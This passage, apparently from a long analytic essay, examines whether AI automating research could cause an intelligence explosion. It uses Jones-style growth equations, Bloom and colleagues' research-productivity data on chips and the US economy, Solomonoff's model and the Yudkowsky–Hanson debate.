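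Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, also puts the burden of proof on believers in the Singularity. In January 2018 he began a series of blog posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. In the second post he announced a further challenge, that believers must explain, consistently with their other claims, "why the Singularity hasn't happened already". He then put the subject off to answer readers' comments.

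The challenge has force even without his development of it. Someone who thinks that better machine designers must lead to an explosion has to explain why design software, which made engineers far better at designing the chips it runs on, did not cause one. "The loop was too weak" is a good answer, but anyone who gives it must then explain why AI would make the loop strong enough.

### The choice of yardstick

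Whether growth has been steady depends on what one measures. The record of the last few decades takes several shapes:

| Measure | What happened | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of new scientific discoveries, as rated by experts | About the same in each period | Linear total, if ratings add up |
| Transistors on a leading chip | 3,500 in 1972, 114 billion in 2022 | Exponential, about 41% a year |
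| American output per head | Average growth of 1.7% a year since 1820 | Exponential, but far slower |
| World output | More than 5% a year in the 1960s, about 3% in the 2010s | Slowing |

The first row comes from Chollet's interview, where he cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked panels of experts to rate major discoveries. Chollet expected the combined importance of each period's discoveries to rise over time if scientific output were exponential, but he describes the graphs as flat. He takes this to mean that progress is linear, which is much slower than steady growth in the economist's sense. A field that starts with 100 units of knowledge and adds ten each decade grows by 10% in the first decade, but by only 5% in the decade after it reaches 200 units. "Constant or slowed" in premise 3 covers both linear progress and steady growth, although they imply different values of E.

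The flat graph may not show linear progress. Kevin Kenny, a reader of Felten's first post, remarked that people mostly perceive proportional rather than absolute change. If experts rate a discovery by how much it added in proportion to what people already knew, equal ratings mean equal percentage gains, and a science that grew exponentially would produce the same flat graph. One can't tell which reading is right without knowing how the experts formed their judgments.

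Chess raises the same problem. In his second post, Felten showed that the best programs' Elo ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the quality of algorithms both grew exponentially. He then asked whether designing machines might be like chess. If intelligence improved at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, it would grow like T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) reports some readers' objection that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality. This is true if quality means the odds of winning.

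Thorstad finds the same pattern in a survey that also covers Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. He invites anyone who dislikes these measures to supply better ones. He points out that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Anyone who claims this must explain what "intelligent" means here, and why computers have not become correspondingly better at designing other machines.

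Rejecting the transistor count does not prove the critics right, because these graphs cover only half of the feedback loop. They show how much better a program gets at a task with more computing power. To judge whether an intelligence explosion is likely, we also need to know how much faster research goes when programs get better.

Suppose doubling computing power adds 50 points to some rating of an AI's skill as a researcher. If every 50 points doubles the flow of new improvements, the logarithm in the first half of the loop cancels out, and this route adds 1 to E. If every 50 points raises the flow by only 5%, the route adds about 0.07. The graph of ratings would be the same straight line in both cases. Felten makes an assumption about how ratings affect the flow of improvements. He finds it "very plausible" from his knowledge of how hard computational problems are, though he says nobody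 can know for sure.

Output figures have a different weakness, in that they may not reflect rising AI capabilities. In a simple model from Felten's fourth post on Freedom to Tinker (2018), the value that AI adds to a task jumps in the brief period after AI passes human performance and changes little before or afterwards. Felten admits that the model is too simple, since doing one task better may help with others. But it shows how an AI's abilities can keep rising quickly while the value it adds to a task barely changes. An intelligence explosion, as a rise in AI capabilities, could therefore be well under way before it showed up in GDP, so steady GDP growth is only indirect evidence about the loop inside AI research.

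The argument also depends on the period examined. Felten's first post claims that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially. In the comments, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that this is true of GDP only since about 1950. World population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether they could still reach 10% or 100% a year, which most people would call a singularity. The long-run record supports his claim that growth accelerated in the past, but it does not show that the acceleration can resume, since rising population drove so much of it.

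### Whether AI is one more tool

The argument depends most on premise 4. AI resembles earlier tools in many ways, but the argument works only if AI also resembles them in its effect on the growth rate.

The best evidence for this is that machines have already overtaken people at many mental tasks without any explosion. A clerk in 1940 might have needed a minute for a calculation that a computer now does in less than a billionth of a second. Perhaps only certain abilities matter, such as planning research or writing software, and growth would jump once machines surpassed people at those. This is reasonable, but its defenders have to explain why those abilities would cause a jump when arithmetic and memory did not. One possible explanation is that scientists still had to do the rest of their work after computers sped up the arithmetic, but would have no work left if an AI could do the rest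 too.

Thorstad considers a related reply, that research gets harder only for human researchers. He compares looking for ideas to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and those left are warier and live deeper down. AI might be better at mastering everything a field has already found out, which human researchers struggle to do, because machines handle large stocks of knowledge well. But he says the fishing-out is a feature of problems, "not agents", so ideas would get harder to find for AI too.

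Thorstad is right that the fish get harder to catch, but the catch also depends on how many people are fishing. If the fish become twice as hard to catch and the number of anglers quadruples, the daily catch still doubles. More human anglers have to come from outside the loop, through more births, more education or more money. If an AI could do research, each improvement would itself add anglers, because the same chips could run more copies or each copy could do more. Whether that would outpace the growing difficulty depends on the size of the two effects, and Thorstad's comparison doesn't include those figures.

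Other inputs might then hold progress back. Thorstad says that better hardware requires mining, building factories and generating energy, among other things, and he doubts that anyone could make all of them thousands of times more efficient overnight. If such inputs have been the main limit on progress, abundant AI thinking will change the growth rate much less than its advocates expect, and AI will look in retrospect like a very good computer. If human thinking has been the main limit, AI would remove a limit that no earlier tool could. The record of steady growth fits both possibilities, because people were adding researchers and nearly everything else that researchers use throughout that period.

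## What steady growth reveals when research effort keeps rising

Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of scientists and engineers doing research and development (R&D) in the United States rose about fivefold, from under 200,000 to nearly a million. American output per head grew no faster at the end of that period than at the beginning. Inferring a weak feedback loop from this steady growth requires accounting for the extra researchers, because feedback strength, E, describes what happens when outside inputs stay fixed.

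If growth stays steady only because people keep adding researchers, E is below 1, so the modern feedback loops were even weaker than they look. But we can't infer from this what would happen if better technology itself supplied the researchers. To find out, we have to compare the growth rates of technology and research effort.

### Romer's assumption and Jones's objection

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer assumed that the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers:

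dA/dt = δLA

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. A fixed number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, so Romer's equation has an E of exactly 1.

Romer's model implies that if 1,000 researchers improve technology by 2% a year, 2,000 would improve it by 4%, which economists call a scale effect. A fivefold rise in researchers should therefore have raised growth from 2% to 10%, but no such increase occurred. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that evidence from industrialised economies contradicts the scale effect in Romer's model and similar models. Young, in *Growth without Scale Effects*, describes the same mismatch across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where R&D effort rose after the Second World War while growth rates stagnated or declined.

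Romer's equation still conflicts with the data if it uses the share of workers who do research instead of their number, which might make sense because a larger economy has more products to improve. Jones (2002) reports that this share tripled in the United States between 1950 and 1993, to just over three quarters of one percent, but growth did not triple.

Young instead argues that a larger market attracts more research but also supports more kinds of product, so researchers spread out among them. If ten times as many researchers work on ten times as many products, each product improves no faster than before. On this account, research on any single product could be as productive as ever, and the national figures would not show it. Testing this requires data on individual products.

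### What each symbol in the Jones equation does

Jones kept Romer's basic idea but relaxed two of its assumptions. His equation is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A and dA/dt are again the level of technology and the flow of improvements. L is research effort, and δ sets the overall pace.

λ (lambda) is the percentage by which the flow of improvements rises when research effort rises by 1% and technology stays the same. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many improvements. It is usually taken to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's results and spend time coordinating. Ord calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". With a λ of 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow by only 41%.

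β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, Ord's "fishing-out effect". The exponent 1 − β is the φ of Kremer's model, the net effect of existing knowledge on new research. If β is 0, the equation has the same E of 1 as Romer's, and if β is 0.5, E is 0.5. If β is above 1, the flow itself shrinks as technology advances, because the lost easy ideas outweigh everything that better knowledge adds.

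Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δL^λ A^(−β)

Whenever β is above 0, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Adding researchers raises the growth rate at first, but faster progress makes ideas become harder to find sooner, and the gain in the growth rate wears off. The level of technology stays permanently higher. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, similarly finds that in idea-based models generally, a larger population raises either the long-run growth rate, as in Romer's model, or the long-run level of income, as in Jones's.

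The returns to research, r, measure this permanent gain as the percentage by which technology eventually rises for each 1% rise in research effort. In the Jones equation, r equals λ/β. (Ord uses r for the exponent called E here.) If r is 2, doubling research effort eventually makes technology 2² = 4 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

### What Bloom and colleagues measured

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents data that can test Young's explanation. The paper defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the amount of research effort, and measures it for single products over several decades, for firms, and for the whole American economy. If Romer's assumption held for single products, their research productivity would stay constant.

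"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" mostly measures research effort by dividing R&D spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, including the money spent on laboratory equipment, so a rise in researchers' pay doesn't count as more research.

For computer chips, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses Moore's law to measure progress and the combined R&D of the main chip makers and their equipment suppliers to measure research effort. For crops, it uses growth in yield per acre, and it counts research both narrowly, including only work on better seeds, and more broadly, adding work on protecting crops from weeds and pests. In medicine, it counts new drugs approved in the United States and, separately, the years of life gained through falling death rates from particular diseases. Good spending figures weren't available for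 those diseases, so it counts scientific publications or clinical trials instead. For the whole economy, it uses total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

| Field | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009, seed research only | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009, with crop protection | 5-fold | 12-fold |
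| New drugs, 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| All cancers, 1975–2006, by clinical trials | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| All cancers, 1975–2006, by publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| US economy since the 1930s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

These results are hard to reconcile with Young's explanation. Research productivity fell steeply for both corn and the number of transistors on a chip. Corn is a single crop and the transistor count is a single measure, so researchers could not have spread out over ever more products in the way he describes.

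The measured fall in research productivity depends a good deal on what counts as effort. For corn, the fall is more than four times as large on the narrow count as on the wide one. For cancer, it nearly disappears when effort is measured by publications instead of clinical trials. On the wide count, research on cotton even became slightly more productive. Nearly all the results show a fall, so the direction is fairly secure, but I would not put much weight on the exact size of any of them outside chips, where the measure of progress is unusually clear.

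Bloom and colleagues compare the number of researchers with the percentage by which technology improves. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short note on an earlier version of the paper, accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by this standard, then questions the standard itself: "But why should that be the benchmark?"

Measuring progress in chips by transistors added instead of percentage growth greatly changes the estimate of research productivity. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added roughly 160,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971. The choice of measure matters much less for the whole economy. Total factor productivity rose only about threefold, so even the absolute gain per researcher fell by a factor of more than ten.

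Percentage growth is still the right standard for judging self-sustaining acceleration, because acceleration means a rising growth rate. But a fall in research productivity by this standard doesn't mean that scientists are getting less done.

### Why steady growth is the normal result

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) that these findings are what people should expect by default, because constant progress from exponentially growing effort is the normal case. The alternative, progress that speeds up in proportion to research effort, would be strange. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, would have been doubling about every 40 days by 2014, instead of every two years.

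Alexander generalises from many fields, but the Jones equation provides a reason for his reading. Suppose research effort grows at a constant rate, g_L, and technology grows at a rate g_A. Adding researchers raises g_A, while ideas becoming harder to find lowers it. When g_A is high, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows, so technology growth slows. When g_A is low, research effort grows faster than the difficulty, so technology growth speeds up. Growth therefore moves towards the rate at which the two effects cancel.

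That rate is easy to find. The growth rate is δL^λ A^(−β), so it stays constant only if L^λ rises in exactly the same proportion as A^β. L^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of effort, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of technology. Therefore

λ × g_L = β × g_A

and, dividing both sides by β × g_L,

g_A / g_L = λ/β = r

Economists call this state balanced growth. Technology and its inputs each grow at a constant rate, though the rates may differ. In that case, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

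A technology that grows at 2% a year could have an r of 5, with research effort growing at 0.4% a year, or an r of 0.3, with effort growing at 6.7% a year. A graph of the technology alone would be the same straight line on a logarithmic scale in both cases. So a critic who knows only that growth has been steady while the number of researchers kept rising can't tell whether the returns to research are high or low.

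We can't infer r from the fall in research productivity either. When growth is steady, progress per researcher must fall exactly as fast as effort rises, whatever the value of r. A rapid fall doesn't necessarily mean that diminishing returns are steep. Bloom and colleagues point out that research productivity in chips fell quickly because research effort grew so quickly, and that diminishing returns were milder there than elsewhere.

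Balanced growth also depends on research effort continuing to grow. The share of workers who do research cannot triple every 43 years forever, because it would eventually pass 100%. In Jones's model, effort can grow no faster than population in the long run unless something other than people supplies it, so technology would grow at r times the rate of population growth. With an r of 0.3 and population growth of 0.7% a year, as in the United States in the 2010s, that is about 0.2% a year. Growth may therefore have been steady over the last 150 years partly because education and research expanded in ways that cannot be repeated. Jones (2002) notes that fewer than a quarter of American adults had finished high school in 1940, compared with more than 80% in 1993.

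### Letting technology supply the researchers

So far, research effort has come from outside the loop. Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that research effort rises in step with technology. Ord writes this as

L = CA

where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the efficiency of the AI software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. (This version leaves out human researchers altogether. More complicated models include both.)

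Putting CA in place of L in the Jones equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held fixed, the exponent of A is the feedback strength, so

E = 1 + λ − β

When humans did the research, E was 1 − β. Closing the loop adds λ to E, because each 1% improvement in technology now also brings 1% more research effort, which raises the flow of improvements by λ%.

E is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Since both are positive, this is the same as r = λ/β being above 1. So once research effort rises in step with technology, progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

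To grow steadily at a rate g, a technology needs research effort to grow at g/r. Closing the loop makes effort grow at g. If r is above 1, that is faster than steady growth requires, so progress speeds up. If r is below 1, effort grows too slowly to sustain growth at g.

Ord stresses that this describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", since AI systems in the model become cheaper to run but no more intelligent. An AI could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower bound. This is reasonable as far as the returns to research go, but the model also assumes that AI labour can replace everything that now goes into research effort, which makes an explosion easier to reach.

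Models of this kind already influence safety planning. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) cite research on economic growth models when they call a runaway loop of automated R&D plausible. They assume that AI capabilities won't jump far ahead of gradual increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort, but they put no limit on progress per calendar year, since the inputs might grow much faster. The Jones equation likewise ties progress to research effort, so the pace in years depends on how quickly effort can rise.

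### Chips and the whole economy

The figures from Bloom and colleagues can be used to calculate r for two historical cases of fairly steady growth. Both calculations use λ = 1, as Bloom and colleagues do when they estimate β.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 41% a year, or 35% with continuous compounding, which the equation uses. Research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or about 6.8% a year. So r is 35/6.8, or about 5, and β is about 0.2. Doubling research effort would eventually raise the number of transistors on a chip to about 32 times what it would otherwise have been.

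In the American economy, total factor productivity grew by an average of about 1.6% a year and research effort by 4.3%, which would put r at 0.37 if growth had been steady. But the growth rate fell by nearly half, because research productivity fell 41-fold while effort rose only 23-fold. Effort would have had to grow by about 5.1% a year to keep growth constant, so r is 1.6/5.1, or about 0.3, and β is about 3.1. Doubling research effort would eventually raise total factor productivity by only about a quarter.

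Now close the loop in both cases, starting from the average growth rates above:

| | Chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of technology per year | 35% | 1.6% |
| Growth of research effort per year | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| r | about 5 | about 0.3 |
| E with research effort held fixed | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| E once effort rises in step with technology | 1.8 | −1.1 |
| Doubling time at the old steady rate | 2 years | 43 years |
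| First doubling after the loop closes | 1.5 years | 98 years |
| Second doubling after the loop closes | 0.9 years | about 420 years |

In chips, research effort had to grow by only 7% a year to sustain 35% growth. A loop that makes effort grow by 35% a year provides five times the growth in effort needed, so progress speeds up. In the whole economy, effort would have to grow by 5.1% a year to sustain growth, but the loop makes it grow by only 1.6%, so growth slows even if every researcher is an AI.

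The row for fixed research effort shows why past data can't settle the question directly. E is below 1 in both columns, as critics of an intelligence explosion would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues for the finding that E is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. That is true of the whole economy, though the 0.8 for chips is not far below 1. But E leaves out the λ that a closed loop would add, and adding 1 to each column takes chips past the threshold while leaving the economy far short of it.

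The chip example resembles earlier work. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law. Neither column is a forecast for AI software, for which researchers have estimated r separately.

### How secure the two numbers are

*The value of λ.* Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, and their data can't show how much of the fall in research productivity comes from crowding and how much from harder ideas. Under balanced growth, this doesn't affect r, which depends only on the two growth rates. It does affect E, which can be rewritten as

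E = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

With a λ of 0.5, E for chips falls from 1.8 to 1.4, and E for the economy rises from −1.1 to just below zero. Chips still accelerate and the economy still slows down, but more gently. AI researchers might also have a different λ from human researchers. A thousand copies of one system could duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people with different training would, while a single copy running a thousand times faster would avoid this duplication entirely.

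The choice of what to count as research effort matters most for the whole economy. Kremer counted the whole population as potential inventors, and his round numbers of 2% growth in technology and 1% growth in population imply an r of 2, which is above the threshold. Using R&D spending instead gives an r of 0.3, which is below it.

Kremer's figure is probably too high. People today are much better educated and more of them do research full time, so research effort has grown faster than population. But 0.3 may be too low. Under 1% of American workers did formal R&D in 1993, and farmers, mechanics and managers have always made improvements that don't appear in any research budget. If much of the rise in R&D spending only moved this informal work into laboratories, true effort grew more slowly than 4.3% a year. For r to exceed 1, effort would have had to grow more slowly than productivity, at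 less than about 1.6% a year. That seems unlikely given how much education and research expanded, but the margin is much narrower than the gap between 0.3 and 1 suggests.

The figure for chips has the opposite problem. It is probably a good deal too high, because Bloom and colleagues count R&D but not spending on chip factories, which also helped make denser chips possible. Suppose, for illustration, that factory spending grew by 15% a year, and that each percentage point of that growth raised the flow of improvements as much as a point of growth in research did. Then β would be (6.8 + 15)/35, or about 0.6, and r for research alone would fall from 5 to 1.6. To push r below 1 and reverse the result, factory spending would have had to grow very fast, by more than about 28% a year.

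Chip makers also benefited from work in optics, chemistry and software that other people paid for. This inflates r in the same way, and nobody has a good figure for how much.

The calculation assumes that a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by exactly 1%. If it raises it by s% instead, E becomes 1 + sλ − β, and r has to be above 1/s. For chips, with an r of 5, s has to be above 0.2, which means that doubling the number of transistors on a chip would have to add at least 15% to research effort. Doubling transistors doesn't double what an AI can do in chip research if the work also needs test chips, measurements and new machines, so even 15% may be harder to reach than it sounds. For the whole economy, s would have to be above 3.1, so a 1% rise in productivity would have to raise research effort by more than 3%.

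The Jones equation treats λ and β as constants, an assumption Cunningham and colleagues deliberately avoid because these values may change over time. An r of 5 is an average over 43 years in which transistors were still large enough to shrink many times. As transistors approach the size of a few atoms, new ideas could get harder to find much faster, and E would then fall, possibly below 1. But a new way of making chips could make more easy improvements possible.

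The data also come from fields where research effort grew slowly. Research effort in chips took 43 years to rise 18-fold. In the closed loop with an E of 1.8, it would rise that much in a little over three years, and no one has seen how quickly a field improves when its research effort grows that fast.

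## The reply that human thinking has been the fixed part of the loop

From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a leading chip rose about three-million-fold, while the researchers' brains stayed the same. People who expect an intelligence explosion base their main reply to the argument from steady growth on this contrast. They argue that past growth was steady because the feedback loop was incomplete. Better technology gave researchers better tools, but it couldn't speed up their thinking or copy their minds, and they expect AI to complete the loop by doing both.

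In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that farming, science and computers all produced compounding gains, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI, however, could run on more processors or rewrite its own code, and the improved version would do the next round of research.

The reply also fills a gap in Chalmers's proportionality thesis of 2010. If people can design a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, the thesis implies that the machine can design another 10% more intelligent again, and so on. But the thesis leaves out how long the design work takes. If every generation takes a year, intelligence grows by a steady 10% a year. Growth accelerates if the more intelligent designers also work faster.

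### Using computers and running on them

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts. In one of these, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend is persuaded to invest and buys a $10,000 bond, but he spends the $500 in interest it pays each year. His income rises once, by half a percent, and then stays the same. If he had reinvested most of the interest every year, his investments would have grown exponentially.

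Yudkowsky thought chip engineers were like the man with one bond. He asked how much Moore's law would slow down if Intel's engineers had ten-year-old computers, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from ten years in the future. He guessed the doubling time would change from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the older computers, or 17 with the newer ones.

He then supposed that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they made. With chips from six doublings ahead, they would think 64 times as fast and make 64 times as much progress per calendar year. If they needed ten years of their own time to get past a technical obstacle, only about two months would pass in the outside world.

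In this thought experiment, Yudkowsky assumed that robots, sensors, factories and the customers who buy the chips keep pace with the faster thinking. He said plainly that none of this was realistic.

His guess about Intel was probably wrong. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel employee called Jed, who had run an AI lab in process engineering there, wrote that the area's progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. He estimated that computers from ten years ahead would let engineers complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But he said that new manufacturing processes, which limit how many transistors fit on a chip, need many physical experiments that faster computers would not speed up. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't known how heavily the work depended on physics simulations.

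Jed's answer weakens the contrast between using computers and running on them, because computers were already feeding back strongly into some parts of chip design and Moore's law still did not accelerate. But it doesn't change the estimate of β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The figure of 0.2 for chips already includes the help engineers got from better computers, so we can still use it to ask what would happen if the engineers themselves ran on the chips.

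### Solomonoff's model

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had worked through this case more than twenty years earlier. Ord retells his model in a simple form. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems running on the newest chips take over the research. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter. However many doublings there are, they all fit into

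2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning with a starting time of 18 months, so his doublings take 18, 9 and 4.5 months and add up to 36. He writes it as an equation for y, the total time the researchers have spent thinking. If computing speed is e^y, and the researchers think at the speed of their computers, then

dy/dt = e^y

Computing speed then increases at a rate proportional to its own square, so the feedback strength, E, is 2, well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

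The original model also includes the cost of the machines. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years if the research community stays the same size. If AI systems double the size of that community, the cost halves every two years. The community grows as people buy more machines, and each dollar buys increasingly more computing power.

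How soon the model reaches infinity depends on the budget. If one year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human computer science community, it takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices make up for most of the cut.

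Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He pointed out that falling costs had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that for technologies nobody had yet discovered "we only have a faith". He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

All these versions leave out diminishing returns. Solomonoff assumed that the growth rate of computing power per dollar was proportional to the number of researchers, and Romer made the same assumption about technology in general five years later.

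The Jones equation corrects this. If research effort rises in proportion to technology and λ is 1, then E is 2 − β. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes two years.

| | β = 0 | β = 0.2 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength, E | 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Returns to research, r | Infinite | 5 | 0.83 |
| First doubling | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Second doubling | 1 year | 1.15 years | 2.3 years |
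| Third doubling | 0.5 years | 0.66 years | 2.6 years |
| Fourth doubling | 0.25 years | 0.38 years | 3.0 years |
| Sum of all doublings | 4 years | 4.7 years | No limit |

With β = 0.2, the historical figure for chips, diminishing returns delay the infinity by only eight months. With β = 1.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and the eleventh takes eight years. In that case there is no explosion, even though AI systems do all the research and get faster with every generation of chips.

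Closing the loop still helps when β is 1.2. With a fixed number of human researchers, the second doubling would take 4.6 years and the third more than ten. So progress could be much faster with AI researchers than with human ones, yet still not accelerate.

The fixed-brain reply therefore works only if the loop closes and r is above 1. Yudkowsky makes an argument that, if sound, would establish the second condition. He claims that any steady rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have kept human engineers from improving computers exponentially, which they did.

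This reply would be right if the number of engineers had stayed the same. But a β of 1.2 is compatible with Moore's law if research effort grows 2.3-fold every two years. In chips, effort grew by only about 7% a year, which is too slow for that, so Yudkowsky's conclusion holds there. In the whole American economy, effort grew faster than productivity, so steady growth depended on a steep rise in effort and the same argument fails.

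Current versions of the reply are mostly about AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems that do all AI research could sustain an explosion on a fixed amount of hardware. Such an explosion wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories, but it would still require r for software to be above 1.

### Extrapolating the curve or its causes

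Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky is about method. Hanson prefers an "outside view", which forecasts an event from the record of similar events rather than from a detailed story of how it will happen. For example, people who plan their Christmas shopping in detail expect to finish much earlier than last year, but last year's date is usually the better guess. Hanson applies this method to AI by looking at earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those brought by farming and industry.

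Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a pattern in the data may hold only as long as its causes stay the same. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. When the American central bank tried to use this by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect higher inflation, and the relationship shifted.

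Moore's law is such a pattern, and it depends partly on how fast engineers think. Yudkowsky imagines minds that think a million times as fast as ours and complete a year of thought in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. They might have to wait for experiments and machinery, but those delays would then set the pace, and the old curve would no longer be a reason to expect 18 months.

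He also complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past events for comparison. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolates Moore's law, Hanson uses past economic transitions, and one online commenter preferred failed prophecies of a new world.

Hanson has a fair objection to the alternative, which is that new abstractions are far too easy to invent and people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones. Yudkowsky's "difficulty" and "knowledge" had no agreed units, and he admitted he could make only vague qualitative predictions. The Jones equation partly meets both demands, since it separates research effort from the difficulty of finding ideas, and economists can estimate it from past data.

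### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

In his 2017 essay, Chollet claimed that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who still run their experiments on ordinary computers. Waiting for experiments might limit them to progress 50 times faster, but if brains were no bottleneck, progress would hardly speed up at all. He guesses that giving researchers of ordinary speed computers 1,000 times faster would speed progress up at most fivefold.

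These are guesses, but they allow a rough calculation. If the same proportions hold for smaller changes, each doubling of thinking speed makes progress about 48% faster, which corresponds to a λ of 0.57. With an r of 5, E is then about 1.45. Solomonoff's first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 years, and the whole series takes about 7.4 years instead of 4.7. So even a large bottleneck of this kind slows an explosion without preventing it. A bottleneck that tightened as thinking sped up would have a larger effect.

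Chollet also argued that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time, so better brains won't change the process much. Yudkowsky calls this argument "precedented, therefore harmless". Hydrogen bombs and supernovas both release energy by fusing light elements, but the fact that people have learned to live with hydrogen bombs is no reason to think they could live with a nearby supernova. Likewise, knowing that two processes both contain feedback loops tells us little about how fast either one runs.

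Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet's claim about linear progress is weaker. He says that a glance at world GDP refutes the idea that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. GDP does show that an economy can grow exponentially, but population and research effort were growing too, so it doesn't show that the loop could have sustained that growth alone. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human institutions and doesn't expect a single AI to have the same trouble.

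This excuse matters because AI might escape a slowdown in science caused by large groups of people working together badly, but not one caused by ideas getting harder to find. Yudkowsky cites a chess game in which adding people evidently didn't add much skill. Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online, led by four chess masters.

For the American economy, r in the Jones equation is about 0.3. If AI researchers had a λ of 1 and faced the same β, their r would be above 1 only if the λ of human researchers had been below 0.3, meaning that twice as many people produced less than 23% more improvements. That is possible, but it would mean that people worked together very poorly, and the data on research productivity can't distinguish poor teamwork from ideas getting harder to find.

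Yudkowsky's other example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself and within three days surpassed the best human play, which had developed over many generations. This is good evidence that a machine doesn't need to retrace human progress at human speed. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play a complete game in moments and determine the winner with certainty. AI researchers often have to wait for a large model to train before they can tell whether a new training method works.

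### How fixed human research capacity really was

An obvious objection is that human research capacity has grown a great deal. There are far more researchers than in 1950, more people finish school, and every researcher has a computer. Tim Tyler, commenting on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, argued that Yudkowsky paid too much attention to neurons, when culture and machines make the difference between mud huts and spaceships. He added that Intel's chips help people worldwide write software and design other components, which Intel's engineers then use.

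This is true, so "fixed" is too strong a word. But the reply only requires that research effort has grown much more slowly than technology. In chips, effort rose by about 0.2% for every 1% rise in the number of transistors. If AI systems did the research and sped up in step with the chips, effort would rise by 1%.

We can even suppose that chip sales paid for the entire rise in effort, so that all of it came from the loop. Then the old loop had an E of about 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, which is what produces steady growth, and a closed loop would have an E of 1.8. (The sum comes to exactly 1 because the 0.8 itself comes from assuming balanced growth, so it isn't separate evidence for the model.)

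If education made each researcher better in ways that wages don't reflect, research effort would have grown faster than estimated, and r would be lower. But to bring r for chips down to 1, this hidden improvement would have had to be about 28% a year for 43 years, and no school system has achieved anything like that. For the whole economy, r is already too low for an explosion, and the same correction would lower it further.

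### Recalcitrance that rises with intelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom summarised the dynamics in a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

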